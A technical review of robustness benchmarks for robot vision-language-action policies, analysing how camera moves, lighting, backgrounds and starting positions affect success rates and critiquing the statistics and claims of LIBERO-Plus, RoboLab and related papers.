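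Newer models have raised the scores without changing which factors are hardest. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested the model ABot-M0 on all 10,030 tasks without training it on any of the changed conditions. It succeeded on 80.0% of them overall, with 94.9% under changed lighting and 94.1% with new backgrounds, but only 65.7% with a moved camera and 60.8% from a changed starting position. The model attempted each variant once, which is enough for an average over a thousand or more variants but doesn't show whether it would fail the same variant twice.

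A model can also be almost unaffected by changes in appearance and still do badly when the camera moves. *w²VLA*, the model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), loses 1.6 points when the lighting changes, 1.1 when the background changes and 0.5 when sensor noise is added. When the camera moves, its score falls by 78.8 points, to 9.8%.

The conference supplement adds a small test on a real robot that picks up cookies. The robot succeeded in 66.7% of trials in the original setting, 40.0% from a changed starting position, and 26.7% with either a moved camera or a new background. The background result is surprising because background was the mildest factor in simulation. Judging by the percentages, there were about 15 trials per factor, which would put the 95% interval around 26.7% at 11 to 52%, too wide to rank the factors.

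### The wrist camera and the black images

Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera to see what the camera contributes. When the external camera moves, the normal version loses 37 points and the version without a wrist camera loses 79. The wrist camera also helps with changes in lighting (a loss of 11 points with it and 27 without) and with noise (20 with it and 44 without). It makes no difference when the background changes.

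The two versions also differ in training, since the normal one has separate weights for each suite. This probably doesn't explain the gap, because another version, with a wrist camera and joint training on all four suites, still scored 57.9% under camera changes.

The version without a wrist camera does slightly better when the starting position changes, at 43.7% against 37.2%. The unfamiliar wrist view at the start may be one reason, as it may have been for π0.5 in MolmoSpaces. A second view doesn't guarantee robustness to a moved external camera, since π0 also receives several images and still fell to 15.8%.

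Fei and colleagues also replaced camera images with black frames. When every image was black, success fell almost to zero, so the policies weren't simply replaying a movement from memory. The three models tested still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3% of rollouts when only the external camera's image was black.

Fei and colleagues use this result to explain why changed lighting lowers several models' scores by only about 10 points. They argue that new lighting mainly affects the external image, while the close-up from the wrist camera stays stable. The black frames show that the wrist view is often enough to finish the task, but not that it stays stable when the lighting changes, and a red lamp colours the close-up too. Something besides the wrist view must also protect some models, because OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera scores 68.2% under changed lighting, while the original OpenVLA,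 which also has no wrist camera, scores 4.4%.

The scores with a black external image are noticeably higher than in MolmoSpaces, where π0.5 succeeded in only 20% of rollouts with the external camera covered. The policies and tasks differ, and so does the familiarity of the scenes. A policy trained in the test scene can partly rely on where things usually are. The layout results fit this explanation, because adding extra objects reduced success only slightly for several of the models, while moving the target object reduced it considerably.

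The language results look similar. In the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one, and when Fei and colleagues asked for butter instead of alphabet soup, the robot still picked up the soup. They conclude that models tend to ignore instructions completely. That conclusion is too strong, at least for OpenVLA-OFT. Rewording could not hurt a policy that ignored the instructions, but on the final benchmark OpenVLA-OFT scores 99.0% with reworded instructions in the Object suite and only 53.2% in the Goal suite.

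### Are these perturbations modest?

The paper's most quoted claim is that performance drops from 95% to below 30% "under modest perturbations", a phrase that remains in the version Fei, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented at the CVPR conference. Three of the ten models come close to this description under camera changes. π0, UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera all fall from around 95% to below 20%. The normal OpenVLA-OFT stays above 30% for every factor.

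The perturbations range from modest to large. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) lists the camera values the benchmark actually uses. The camera swings sideways around the scene by up to 75° in either direction, but its elevation changes by only 0 or 15°. The "15 to 75°" in the appendix is therefore a loose description, and one of the example images shows a sideways swing of only 8°.

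A person would hardly notice if the camera moved 2° around the table, but a 75° move takes it most of the way from the front to the side. A change that large is closer to another laboratory installing its camera in a different place than to someone accidentally knocking the tripod.

The simple policy discussed earlier converts pixels into tabletop positions by a fixed rule. For comparison, the table shows how far it would miss an object at the mild and strong ends of each range.

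| Camera change | Mild end | Strong end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn on the spot, object 1 m away | 2°: 3.5 cm | 10°: 17.6 cm |
| Swing around the scene, object 15 cm from its centre | 15°: 3.9 cm | 75°: 18.3 cm |
| Greater distance, object 15 cm from the centre | 1.01 times: 0.1 cm | 2.00 times: 7.5 cm |

With 1.5 cm to spare on either side of the object, this policy would work only up to about 1.11 times the original distance. Real policies can be more tolerant, as OpenVLA-OFT's 59.7% shows. "Modest" is a defensible description of the lower end of the range but a poor one of the upper end.

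Other benchmarks based on LIBERO use different limits for camera changes. Sawada and Kasahara's strongest setting swings the camera sideways by at most 27.9°. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), which ties each perturbation to a physical change in the hardware, rotates the external camera on its mount by 2 to 25°. By comparison, LIBERO-Plus moves the camera extremely far around the scene but rotates it fairly little in place.

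The single-factor table doesn't show how large a change a policy can tolerate, because each score averages over the whole range. A policy that fails at 5° could have a similar average to one that works up to 50°. Finding the limit requires a curve of success against the physical size of the change.

LIBERO-Plus sorts its variants into five difficulty levels by how many of four models (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST and UniVLA) solved them, not by the intensity of the perturbation. All four solved the Level 1 variants, exactly three solved each Level 2 variant, and so on up to Level 5, which none solved. Averaged over these four models, the success rate is therefore 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0% by construction, however far the camera moved. Fei and colleagues nevertheless plot success as if the levels measured intensity.

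For other models, the levels mostly show whether the same variants are difficult. The camera levels are also very uneven in size. A variant can be in Level 1 only if UniVLA solved it, and UniVLA solved only 1.8% of the 1,599 camera variants, so Level 1 can include at most about 30 of them.

### Two factors at once

To test whether factors interact, Fei and colleagues varied six of the seven, one at a time and in all 15 pairs, and ran OpenVLA-OFT for 2,000 rollouts per condition. They left out language because the models' apparent robustness to it could be misleading.

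Write s₀₀ for the success rate with neither perturbation, s₁₀ with only the first, s₀₁ with only the second and s₁₁ with both, and let T be the sum of the four. Dividing each rate by T gives that condition's share of all successes, assuming that every condition gets equally many rollouts. The measure of interaction is the covariance of the two perturbations among these successes:

Δ = s₁₁/T − [ (s₁₀ + s₁₁)/T ] × [ (s₀₁ + s₁₁)/T ].

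In an invented example, the success rate is 0.97 with neither perturbation, 0.60 with only the first, 0.77 with only the second and 0.40 with both. The sum of these rates, T, is 2.74. The share of successes with both perturbations is 0.40/2.74, or 0.146. The share with the first, whether or not the second is present, is (0.60 + 0.40)/2.74, or 0.365, and the corresponding share for the second is (0.77 + 0.40)/2.74, or 0.427. The product of these last two shares is 0.156, so Δ is 0.146 − 0.156, or about −0.010.

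A value of −0.010 sounds negligible, but the scale of Δ is misleading. Multiplying out the formula gives

Δ = ( s₀₀ s₁₁ − s₁₀ s₀₁ ) / T²,

which is zero exactly when s₁₁ = s₁₀ s₀₁ / s₀₀. In other words, Δ tests whether success rates multiply. In the example, the first perturbation preserves 62% of the original successes and the second preserves 79%. If the rates multiplied, the policy would succeed in 47.6% of rollouts with both. It succeeds in 40%, so the tiny Δ corresponds to a shortfall of nearly 8 percentage points.

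Multiplication is a reasonable baseline, but you could also expect the losses to add up. The first perturbation lowers the result by 37 points and the second by 20, which together would bring 97% down to exactly 40%. Under this additive baseline, the same four numbers show no interaction.

In the real data, all 15 pairs of factors have a lower success rate than multiplying the two factors' separate effects would give. The table shows five of these pairs, using 97.1% as the success rate without perturbations. The last column compares each pair with the harder of its two factors alone.

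| Pair | If rates multiplied | Observed | Relative to the harder factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background and camera | 50.6% | 37.7% | −34% |
| Background and noise | 63.1% | 51.1% | −29% |
| Background and light | 72.5% | 67.1% | −18% |
| Camera and robot start | 23.1% | 19.1% | −51% |
| Light and robot start | 33.1% | 29.7% | −24% |

In the first row, adding a new background when the camera has also moved lowers success from 57.3% to 37.7%. New backgrounds do little damage by themselves, so testing one factor at a time would understate their effect.

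Fei and colleagues found a statistically significant interaction (p below 0.05) in 12 of the 15 pairs. Their chi-square test is conservative because it uses only the number of successes and ignores how many rollouts failed. Including the failures brings all 15 pairs below 0.05. However, both calculations assume that the rollouts are independent, which is not entirely true of 2,000 rollouts spread over 40 tasks.

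One plausible cause is a limited margin for error. Suppose a grasp tolerates an error of 1.5 cm, and a displaced camera and a blurred image each add 1 cm in the same direction. The grasp succeeds with either one alone but fails with both. Fei and colleagues instead attribute the interaction to entangled internal representations and call generalisation "intrinsically non-decomposable". Success rates can't distinguish between these explanations, and the pairwise test covers only one model.

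### Why an earlier study found little compounding

Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) concluded nearly the opposite in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*. They found that most pairs of factors do not compound, and suggested that researchers can study the factors separately.

Part of their evidence comes from a real robot that picks up objects such as a drinks can or a bag of crisps. It succeeded in 91.7% of trials under the original conditions, 88.9% with new backgrounds, 83.3% with new lighting, 80.6% with new distracting objects, 52.8% with new table textures and 45.8% with new camera orientations. The camera was also the hardest factor here, and the background the easiest.

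Xie and colleagues tested the same patterned paper behind the workspace and on the table, and it reduced performance far more on the table. This suggests a problem with the background score in LIBERO-Plus, which combines room and surface textures in one factor. Its mild average could include a small effect from room textures and a larger one from surface textures.

A new table texture alone gave 52.8%, and the results were close when it was combined with a new background (55.6%) or new distractors (50.0%). In simulation, Xie and colleagues tested all 21 pairs of seven factors on three tasks. For 16 pairs, the success rate was within 6%, in relative terms, of the rate for the harder factor alone.

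Unlike Δ, this measure uses the harder of the two factors as its baseline. It therefore counts two factors as compounding when the pair is clearly harder than that factor alone, even if the success rates multiply. The invented example has a relative difference of −33%. If the policy succeeded with both perturbations in 58% of rollouts instead of 40%, Xie and colleagues' measure would show almost no compounding, while Δ would be positive, at about 0.012.

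The choice of measure doesn't explain the disagreement. All 15 pairs in LIBERO-Plus score between 18 and 51% below the harder factor alone, so they all compound by Xie and colleagues' own standard. Conversely, the real-robot pairs show no negative interaction when measured by Δ. Multiplication predicts 51.2% for the new table texture with a new background and 46.4% with new distractors, and the robot did slightly better in both cases. But these scores probably rest on about 36 trials each, so a true shortfall of 5 or even 10 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

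The size of the changes is a more promising explanation. Xie and colleagues moved the simulated camera by at most 2.5 to 7.5 cm along each axis, depending on the setting, which is much smaller than a swing of 75°. Mild factors also make compounding hard to detect with their measure. If the easier factor removes only 5% of successes and the effects multiply, the success rate with both factors will be only 5% below the rate with the harder factor alone, which is within their 6% band.

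*Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (2024) offers some support. In its real-robot tests, policies generally had more trouble combining factor values that were further from the base setting. The question was slightly different, because the policies had seen each changed value separately during training.

Training is the other major difference. OpenVLA-OFT learned from LIBERO's standard scenes. Xie and colleagues trained their simulated policies in 5 to 100 environments with different values for every factor. The largest loss from a single factor fell from 40 points with 5 environments to less than 10 with 100. On the real robot, they tested pairs of the factors that varied most in the training data. A policy trained on such varied scenes can probably better tolerate a change in a second factor.

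Large changes and uniform training should each make interactions worse. LIBERO-Plus has both, so the two studies can't show which matters more. Running OpenVLA-OFT with camera shifts of a few centimetres would help separate their effects. Until someone does, it seems safest to assume that factors compound for a policy trained in one fixed setting.

### Following the same starting arrangement

Both measures use averages, which don't show whether two factors make the same rollouts fail. Suppose 75% of rollouts succeed under each of two perturbations. The failures could fall in the same quarter of the starting arrangements or in two quarters that don't overlap, and the single-factor scores would be identical.

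Sawada and Kasahara selected 400 combinations of task, starting arrangement and perturbation settings, and ran six policies on each one seven times, once under each of six perturbations and once under all six together. They did this at three severities. An emergent failure is a case where the policy succeeds under each perturbation alone but fails under all six together. A compensated success is a case where the policy fails under at least one perturbation alone but succeeds under all six together.

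These two outcomes can cancel out in an average. In one condition, their rates did not differ significantly, yet 29.0% of the combinations had changed outcome; the highest share in any condition was 34.5%. For a policy called VLA-JEPA at the mildest severity, 75% of the failures under all six perturbations were emergent, so testing one factor at a time would have missed most of them.

Some of these changes could be due to chance, because many policies choose their actions partly at random. A policy that fails 5% of its rollouts at random, whatever the conditions, would pass all six separate tests in only 74% of cases (0.95⁶). It would then produce compensated successes in about 25% of combinations without any compensation taking place. Sawada and Kasahara reran the policies that act partly at random and found that the rates stayed within a few percentage points, but purely random failures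 would also give stable rates. A stronger test would be to repeat every combination several times and check whether the same ones change outcome.

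## RoboLab: which camera positions go with success

Every policy in the LIBERO-Plus tests had trained on demonstrations from the same simulator that was later used to test it. It had seen the same kitchens from the same camera position, so its high score in the original setting partly reflects familiarity. The policies were clearly also using what they saw, because they failed almost completely when every camera image was black. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment*, a July 2026 post, therefore overstates the problem when it claims that such a score reveals only that the model memorised the set-up. Still, the scores don't measure how much of the policies' skill would survive in an unfamiliar scene.

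Yang and colleagues test five policies in RoboLab, the NVIDIA benchmark whose scene generator was described earlier. All five had their final training on DROID, a dataset of real robot demonstrations. The paper describes them as trained exclusively on DROID, which is slightly inaccurate. According to *MolmoB0T* (2026), a study of policies trained in simulation, π0 and π0.5 first learned from more than 10,000 hours of real-world data. For the camera tests, it matters more that none of the five trained in RoboLab, so they could not have learned the quirks of its scenes.

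This separation makes a high score more meaningful but a low one harder to interpret, since a policy may fail because it can't do the task or because it handles simulated images poorly. Yang and colleagues try to reduce the second kind of failure by matching the cameras to the real DROID robot and using an office-like background with natural light, but they acknowledge that a visual gap remains. The gap seems to affect some policies much more than others. On six simple tasks in a preprint version of the paper, π0.5 did about equally well on a real robot and in simulation, while π0 succeeded in 63.2% of real trials and only 18.0% of simulated ones.

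### 28% over 120 tasks

The RoboLab-120 benchmark has 120 tabletop tasks, such as packing canned food into a bin or stacking blocks in a given colour order. Each policy attempts each task ten times.

| Policy | Success rate | Score with partial credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | 0.43 |
| π0-FAST | 15.5% | 0.27 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 7.2% | 0.17 |
| π0 | 5.0% | 0.12 |
| PaliGemma | 3.4% | 0.10 |

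π0.5 completed 336 of its 1,200 runs. Partial credit counts the steps of a task that the robot finished, and on the 17 most complex tasks π0.5 earned a score of 0.44 with a success rate of only 13.5%. It often got some way into a long task before failing. Length isn't the whole problem, though, because π0.5 did no better on the simple tasks (29.7%) than on the moderate ones (31.5%).

Several difficulties contribute to π0.5's 28% success rate. Only 68 of the benchmark's 99 object words occur in DROID's vocabulary, so some instructions contain unfamiliar nouns. Vaguer instructions for the same tasks lowered the success rate to 15.3%. The 28% therefore fairly summarises how π0.5 performs on new tasks in a new simulator, but it doesn't isolate the effect of changing simulators.

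The margin of error also depends on what you want to estimate. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), which follows the benchmark's published protocol, notes that all ten runs of a task start from the same scene and differ only through randomness in the policy and the simulator. Treating the 1,200 runs as independent gives an interval of about 25 to 31%. If the correlation between two runs of the same task were, for illustration, 0.5, the runs would be equivalent to about 218 independent ones, and the interval would widen to 22 to 34%. The wider interval is the relevant one for estimating performance on tabletop tasks in general.

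Later systems score much higher. On a copy of NVIDIA's leaderboard from mid-November 2026, π0.5 is tied for 11th place, and the leader, AMP1, succeeds in 86.0% of runs. NVIDIA classes AMP1 as an agentic language model. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* describes a RoboLab test in which the agent receives noise-free depth images and the cameras' exact intrinsics and extrinsics. Such an agent can in principle calculate a correction for a displaced camera if the simulator also supplies the new position. A high score obtained with that information would be little evidence of how well a policy copes when a camera has moved and nobody has recalibrated it.

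### Two easy tasks under changed conditions

Most policies fail so often on the full benchmark that changing the conditions would have no measurable effect. Yang and colleagues therefore vary the conditions on two easy tasks, putting a banana in a bowl and putting a banana and a cube in a bowl. The project's software guide recommends the first task for sanity checks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

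| Variation | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light: colour | 96.7 | 93.3 | 6.7 |
| Light: strong shadows | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Light: dim | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Light: overexposed | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Background | 85 | 70 | 25 |
| Table texture | 87.5 | 60 | 22.5 |
| Objects moved within 10 cm | 95 | 55 | 22.5 |
| Objects moved within 20 cm | 95 | 40 | 20 |
| Objects moved within 30 cm | 62.5 | 35 | 17.5 |
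| External camera moved | 85 | 45 | 50 |
| Wrist camera moved | 60 | 25 | 10 |

The table has no row for the nominal condition, so some of the paper's conclusions can't be checked. The paper says that new backgrounds and table textures reduce success by less than 5%. That would be true of π0.5 only if its nominal success rate were about 90%, yet it succeeded in 97 to 100% of runs under three of the four lighting changes. If its nominal rate is also around 97%, a new background lowers its success rate by 12 points.

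π0.5 succeeds in 90–100% of runs under shadows, colour shifts and a 500-fold change in light intensity, but π0-FAST falls to 70% in dim light, and π0 fails every run with strong shadows or overexposure. The paper's general claim that the models are robust to these lighting changes, "with 90–100% success", is therefore wrong.

Lighting clearly affects π0's success rate, at least in this simulator. π0 succeeded in 70% of runs in dim light and in none with shadows. These percentages fit ten runs each, which would mean seven successes in dim light. If the type of light made no difference, all seven would fall among the dim runs only about once in 650 times. The shadow result alone would not be enough to show an effect, because without a nominal score we couldn't rule out that π0 simply can't do these tasks in simulation. It succeeded in about 20% of runs when the objects moved, and a policy with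 a true success rate of 20% would fail all ten runs about once in nine attempts.

Every policy in the table does worse with a moved wrist camera than with a moved external camera. The gap is 25 percentage points for π0.5, 20 for π0-FAST and 40 for π0. The success rates are consistent with 20 runs each, ten per task. With 20 runs, the 95% interval for π0.5 is 64 to 95% when the external camera is moved and 39 to 78% when the wrist camera is moved, so the π0.5 result alone is weak evidence of a difference. Across all three policies, the totals would be 36 successes in 60 runs with the external camera moved and 19 in 60 with the wrist camera moved. If it made no difference which camera was moved, a gap that large would occur about one time in 500.

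The appendix puts the margin of error for ten runs at about 30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 runs for claims about a single task, about ten times as many as the camera comparison has.

### From a successful run back to the camera position

A sweep normally starts from a condition and measures the success rate. In their sensitivity analysis, Yang and colleagues instead start from success and use neural posterior estimation to infer which camera positions the successful runs had. A posterior is a probability distribution over unknown quantities, given an observation. Here, the unknown quantities are the camera displacements, and the observation is a success.

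First, the simulator draws camera displacements at random. The policy then attempts the task, and the program records the displacements ξ together with the outcome x, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. After N runs, a neural network with weights φ learns a distribution q over displacements for each outcome. Its training minimises

−(1/N) Σ log q( ξᵢ | xᵢ ; φ ),

which rewards the network for giving high probability to displacements that actually occurred with each outcome. The researchers run 50 passes over the data. They then set the outcome to success and draw 5,000 displacements from the trained network. From these they calculate an average and a range that contains 95% of the draws.

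The 5,000 draws take little compute because they don't require running a real or simulated robot. They make the plotted curve smooth but add no information beyond the original rollouts.

The network approximates a result that follows from Bayes' rule:

p(ξ | success) = S(ξ) p(ξ) / P(success).

As before, S(ξ) is the success rate under conditions ξ, and p(ξ) is the distribution from which the simulator draws them. P(success) is the average success rate over all draws.

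Suppose that small, medium and large camera displacements are equally likely, and that a policy succeeds in 90% of runs with small displacements, 50% with medium ones and 10% with large ones. Its average success rate is 50%. Small displacements make up 0.9/1.5, or 60%, of its successes, medium ones 33% and large ones 7%. The table adds a second policy that succeeds a tenth as often at each displacement size.

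| Displacement | Success rate, first policy | Success rate, second policy | Share of successes, either policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Large | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The two posteriors are identical, although the first policy is useful when the camera is nearly in place and the second is useless at every displacement. This is because the posterior shows how the success rate at one displacement compares with the rate at another, but not how high either rate is. RoboLab interprets a broad posterior as a sign of robustness in its appendix, but a policy that succeeds in 1% of runs at every displacement would have the broadest posterior possible.

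Rearranging the formula to S(ξ) = p(ξ | success) P(success) / p(ξ) restores the missing level. For small displacements, this gives 0.60 × 0.50 / 0.333 = 0.90 for the first policy and 0.60 × 0.05 / 0.333 = 0.09 for the second. A posterior plot printed with the average success rate and the range of draws would therefore contain everything an ordinary sensitivity curve does.

NVIDIA claims in its post that the method can "pinpoint exactly which environmental variable is responsible" for a drop in performance. This is partly justified, because the simulator sets the conditions at random. If successful runs tend to have small wrist-camera displacements, larger displacements probably cause failures. Measuring the size of the drop, however, requires the success rates.

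### How sharp is the peak for the wrist camera?

For all the policies analysed, the posterior for the wrist camera's displacement peaks sharply near zero, while the external camera's is broader. Yang and colleagues conclude that performance depends critically on the wrist camera. The success rates in the table are also consistent with a greater effect from the wrist camera than from the external one, but there are reasons to doubt the exact shape of the peak.

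The analysis can give the same value to a serious camera displacement and a mild one, because it adds the distance a camera has moved, in metres, to the angle it has turned, in radians. A 10 cm move counts as 0.10 and a 5° turn as 0.09. Treating these as almost equal is about right for an external camera 1 m from the object, where the move would shift a reach by 10 cm and the turn by 8.7 cm under the fixed pixel rule discussed earlier. For a wrist camera 20 cm from the object, the move would still shift the reach by 10 cm, but the turn would shift it by only 1.7 cm.

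RoboLab also doesn't give the range over which the simulator randomised the cameras' position and orientation, although it gives limits of 10, 20 and 30 cm for the objects. The range can't be recovered from the prior in the appendix, which rescales every quantity to run from 0 to 1. Without the range in metres and degrees, readers can't tell how carefully to mount a camera. They also can't tell whether the two cameras moved by similar amounts. If the wrist camera moved further relative to its distance from the object, that alone could explain part of the gap between 85 and 60%.

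Small displacements are probably also scarce in the data. If the simulator draws positions evenly inside a sphere around the nominal one, only about one in eight, or two or three of 20 runs, would fall within half the radius. The analysis corrects for uneven sampling by giving more weight to rare displacements. With this sampling, a run at a quarter of the radius would count 16 times as much as one at the edge, so the peak near zero could come largely from a few heavily weighted runs. Yang and colleagues define a measure of the effective number of runs after weighting, but the appendix doesn't report its value.

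Another problem arises if the network learned from runs in which only one camera moved. The table lists the cameras separately, which suggests that they moved one at a time. The wrist camera would then have zero displacement in every run where an external camera moved. π0 would have ten successes with its wrist camera exactly in place and two with it displaced, so its posterior for the wrist camera would concentrate at zero regardless of how sensitive π0 is to that camera's position. The weighting is meant to correct this too, but it works poorly when so many runs share exactly the same value.

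The result for object positions is also ambiguous. Success peaks when objects are about 0.5 m from the robot, and the researchers think this is probably because of the arm's reach. But the coordinates supplied to the scene generator place the centre of the table 0.55 m from the robot. If the objects in these two tasks started near the centre, most of the sampled positions would have been at about that distance, whether or not the policy succeeded.

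So the plain success rates are the best evidence about the wrist camera. The MolmoSpaces test with covered cameras is consistent with them, since π0.5's performance fell more without its wrist view than without its external one.

Such sensitivity to turns of the wrist camera is more likely to come from training than from geometry. Turning a camera causes smaller errors at close range, and a policy could also steer by the gap between the fingers and the object. The DROID demonstrations were recorded in many rooms, with the external camera in different places but the wrist camera on a standard mount. Training on them therefore probably teaches a policy to tolerate changes in the external view, but gives it little exposure to views from a displaced wrist camera.

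### Why LIBERO-Plus makes the external camera look worse

The LIBERO-Plus and RoboLab results on camera position conflict less than they seem to. In LIBERO-Plus, moving the external camera lowered success rates more on average than any other change, while in RoboLab, π0.5 still succeeds in 85% of runs with that camera moved.

LIBERO-Plus never moves the wrist camera on its mount, so its results can't show whether moving that camera does more harm than moving the other one. Its closest test changes the arm's starting position, which also changes the wrist camera's view. This reduced success almost as much as moving the other camera, although the unfamiliar arm position could account for some of the loss.

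RoboLab and LIBERO-Plus may also differ greatly in how far they move the camera. If the camera is 1 m from the centre, the largest swing in LIBERO-Plus, 75°, moves it 1.22 m in a straight line and turns it 1.31 radians, which is about 2.5 on RoboLab's combined scale. An 8° swing would score only 0.28. If RoboLab's displacements were closer to the 8° swing, high success rates would be unsurprising.

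The training data is another possible factor. *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (2025) compares policies in simulated tasks with fixed and randomised scenes. Policies that aren't given the camera's extrinsics often infer its position from the static background. This works while the camera and background keep their usual relation, but fails when the camera or the workspace geometry changes. Policies trained on LIBERO could easily learn this shortcut. DROID covers many rooms, so a particular background is a much poorer guide to the camera's position.

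Two models appear in both tests, though with different final training.

| External camera moved | LIBERO-Plus | RoboLab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| π0 | 15.8% | 50% |
| π0-FAST | 66.4% | 45% |

π0 does better in RoboLab, as you would expect if varied training helped, but π0-FAST does worse. Neither comparison is clean, because the tasks and the camera ranges differ and the RoboLab policies also have to cope with unfamiliar simulated images. The previous section showed that factors can compound, so a moved camera may do more harm on top of that visual gap than it would alone.

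Results in *MolmoB0T* partly support the explanation based on training data. On a simulated picking task with 1,000 episodes, π0.5 succeeded in 7.0% of runs with a fixed external camera and 8.0% with a randomly placed one. Random placement didn't reduce success, but the rate was already so low that it had little room to fall. On real robots, the DROID versions of π0 and π0.5 improved greatly when the researchers limited the variation in the external camera's position. DROID's external views are mostly from over the robot's left or right shoulder, so its policies were trained on many rooms viewed from a fairly narrow set of directions. Their tolerance for a moved external camera probably doesn't extend far beyond those views.

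## Policies trained to withstand camera changes

One way to help a policy that copes only with views like those in its training data is to add more views. Fei and colleagues tried this on LIBERO-Plus by generating more than 20,000 demonstrations under changed conditions and retraining OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its success rate with a moved external camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but it still succeeded in only 30.3% of rollouts when the arm started from a different position.

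The results for the two factors probably differ so much because only a new starting position changes the movement the robot has to make. If the camera alone moves, the policy has to learn that many different images call for the same action. Covering the movements needed from different starting positions takes more varied demonstrations.

### Training and testing with one generator

The policy that scored 92.8% was trained on scenes from the same generator that produced its test scenes. LIBERO-Plus moves its camera around the scene at only two elevations, and all its variants share one renderer, one object library and 40 tasks. A policy can overfit to these regularities, doing well on unseen scenes from the same generator without learning to cope with camera changes in general.

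Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, tested the retrained policy on the LIBERO tasks with camera positions from another study, which used a different placement rule. It succeeded in 88.1% of rollouts with small shifts, 65.5% with medium ones and 42.1% with large ones, or 65.2% on average. The ordinary OpenVLA-OFT averaged 50.3%. Retraining therefore raised success by 15 points on these positions, compared with 37 points on the generator's own.

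Those 15 points are an average of large gains and clear losses. The retrained policy did far better on the Object and Long suites (72.4% against 15.7%, and 49.2% against 13.7%), but worse on Spatial (67.1% against 90.0%) and Goal (72.0% against 81.7%). Some of the losses may come from training one set of weights for all four suites. The large shifts may also lie outside the range that LIBERO-Plus covers, which would explain part of the fall to 42.1%. Still, this was a mild change of generator, because the simulator, objects and tasks stayed the same.

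A published LIBERO-Plus score is therefore hard to interpret unless you know whether the policy trained on the benchmark's data. *MemoryVLA++* (2026), which adds a memory and a world model to a VLA, reports overall scores of 73.1% without that data and 82.7% with it, while OpenVLA-OFT scores 67.9% and 79.6%. Comparing MemoryVLA++'s 73.1% with OpenVLA-OFT's 79.6% would wrongly rank OpenVLA-OFT higher. *MemoryVLA++* also reports the best result from tests on the benchmark every 10,000 training steps. Over 60,000 steps, this is probably the best of six tests, which makes the scores slightly optimistic.

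### A way round the test

LIBERO-Plus never moves the wrist camera, so a policy can rely mostly on the wrist view and make little use of the image from the moved camera. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore mask the wrist view during both training and testing in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They argue that without masking, a high score might not come from better handling of the moved camera.

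A policy that ignored the external camera would score the same at every camera position, and a reader could easily mistake that for robustness. The wrist-camera and black-image tests by Fei and colleagues suggest that this is a serious concern.

Many real robots have a wrist camera, and for them a score with both views is a better guide to what happens after someone knocks the tripod camera than a score with the wrist view masked. It is a poor guide if the wrist mount also shifts or the object in the gripper blocks the wrist camera's view. Ideally, researchers would report both scores.

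Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of score can't be ranked on the same leaderboard. π0.5 reached 74.7% with the wrist view masked, after training on LIBERO-Plus's public camera data. That is 18 points below the retrained OpenVLA-OFT, but the policies and their training details also differ, so the gap doesn't measure the wrist camera's contribution.

### Making two views agree on one action

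Huang and colleagues propose a remedy for policies that generate actions by flow matching, such as π0.5. These policies start from random numbers and gradually turn them into a sequence of arm movements. At each stage, the network outputs a velocity, which gives the direction and rate at which the numbers should change. Let a be the demonstrated action sequence, ε the random starting numbers, and t a time that runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished action). Training uses the intermediate points

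x = tε + (1 − t)a,

and the correct velocity at each of them is u = ε − a.

To make a training pair, the simulator returns to a stored moment of a demonstration and renders it twice, from the usual camera and from a displaced one. Only the image differs, so the correct action is the same. If the network predicts velocity v₀ from the first image and v₁ from the second, the loss is

½( |v₀ − u|² + |v₁ − u|² ) + λ|v₀ − v₁|².

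The first part trains each view on the correct action. The second part penalises disagreement between the views.

Both views have the same target, so the first part already penalises disagreement between their predictions. The second part increases that penalty without changing the penalty on the error of their mean. If m is the mean of the two predictions and d is half their difference, the first part equals |m − u|² + |d|² and the second equals 4λ|d|². With λ = 0.1 and the way the program averages the two parts, disagreement counts about 2.8 times as much as in ordinary training.

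The researchers made 338,575 such pairs from 2,000 LIBERO demonstrations and used them to train π0.5. The table shows success rates in per cent, all with the wrist view masked.

| Training | Usual camera | Moved camera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual camera only | 91.1 | 16.8 |
| LIBERO-Plus camera data | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| Rendered pairs, no consistency term | 93.6 | 79.8 |
| Rendered pairs with consistency term | 94.2 | 87.2 |
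| Consistency term with mismatched pairs | 50.8 | 25.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from the rendered pairs, which add 63 points on their own. The consistency term adds another 7.4 points. This gain is unlikely to be due to chance, because three training runs without the term scored between 79.2 and 80.7%, and three with it scored between 86.9 and 87.6%.

In the last row, the consistency term compares images from different moments, which pushes the policy towards the same action regardless of the scene. The resulting collapse in performance confirms that the images in each pair have to come from the same moment. It is weaker evidence that matched pairs help, because a penalty like this would damage almost any policy. Comparing the third and fourth rows gives better evidence on whether they help.

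These tests draw their camera positions from the same distribution as the training pairs, so they share the weakness of the LIBERO-Plus retraining. Huang and colleagues therefore also trained on part of each camera range and tested on the rest. Beyond the outer edge of the training range, the consistency term helped with sideways swings, camera distance and turns on the spot in both training runs. But it made performance worse at a new elevation. After training with views raised by 8°, the policy did worse at 15° than the version without the term. Inside the restricted range the two versions performed similarly, which is puzzling because the term produced a gain of 7.4 points in the main experiment, where all the tests were within the training range.

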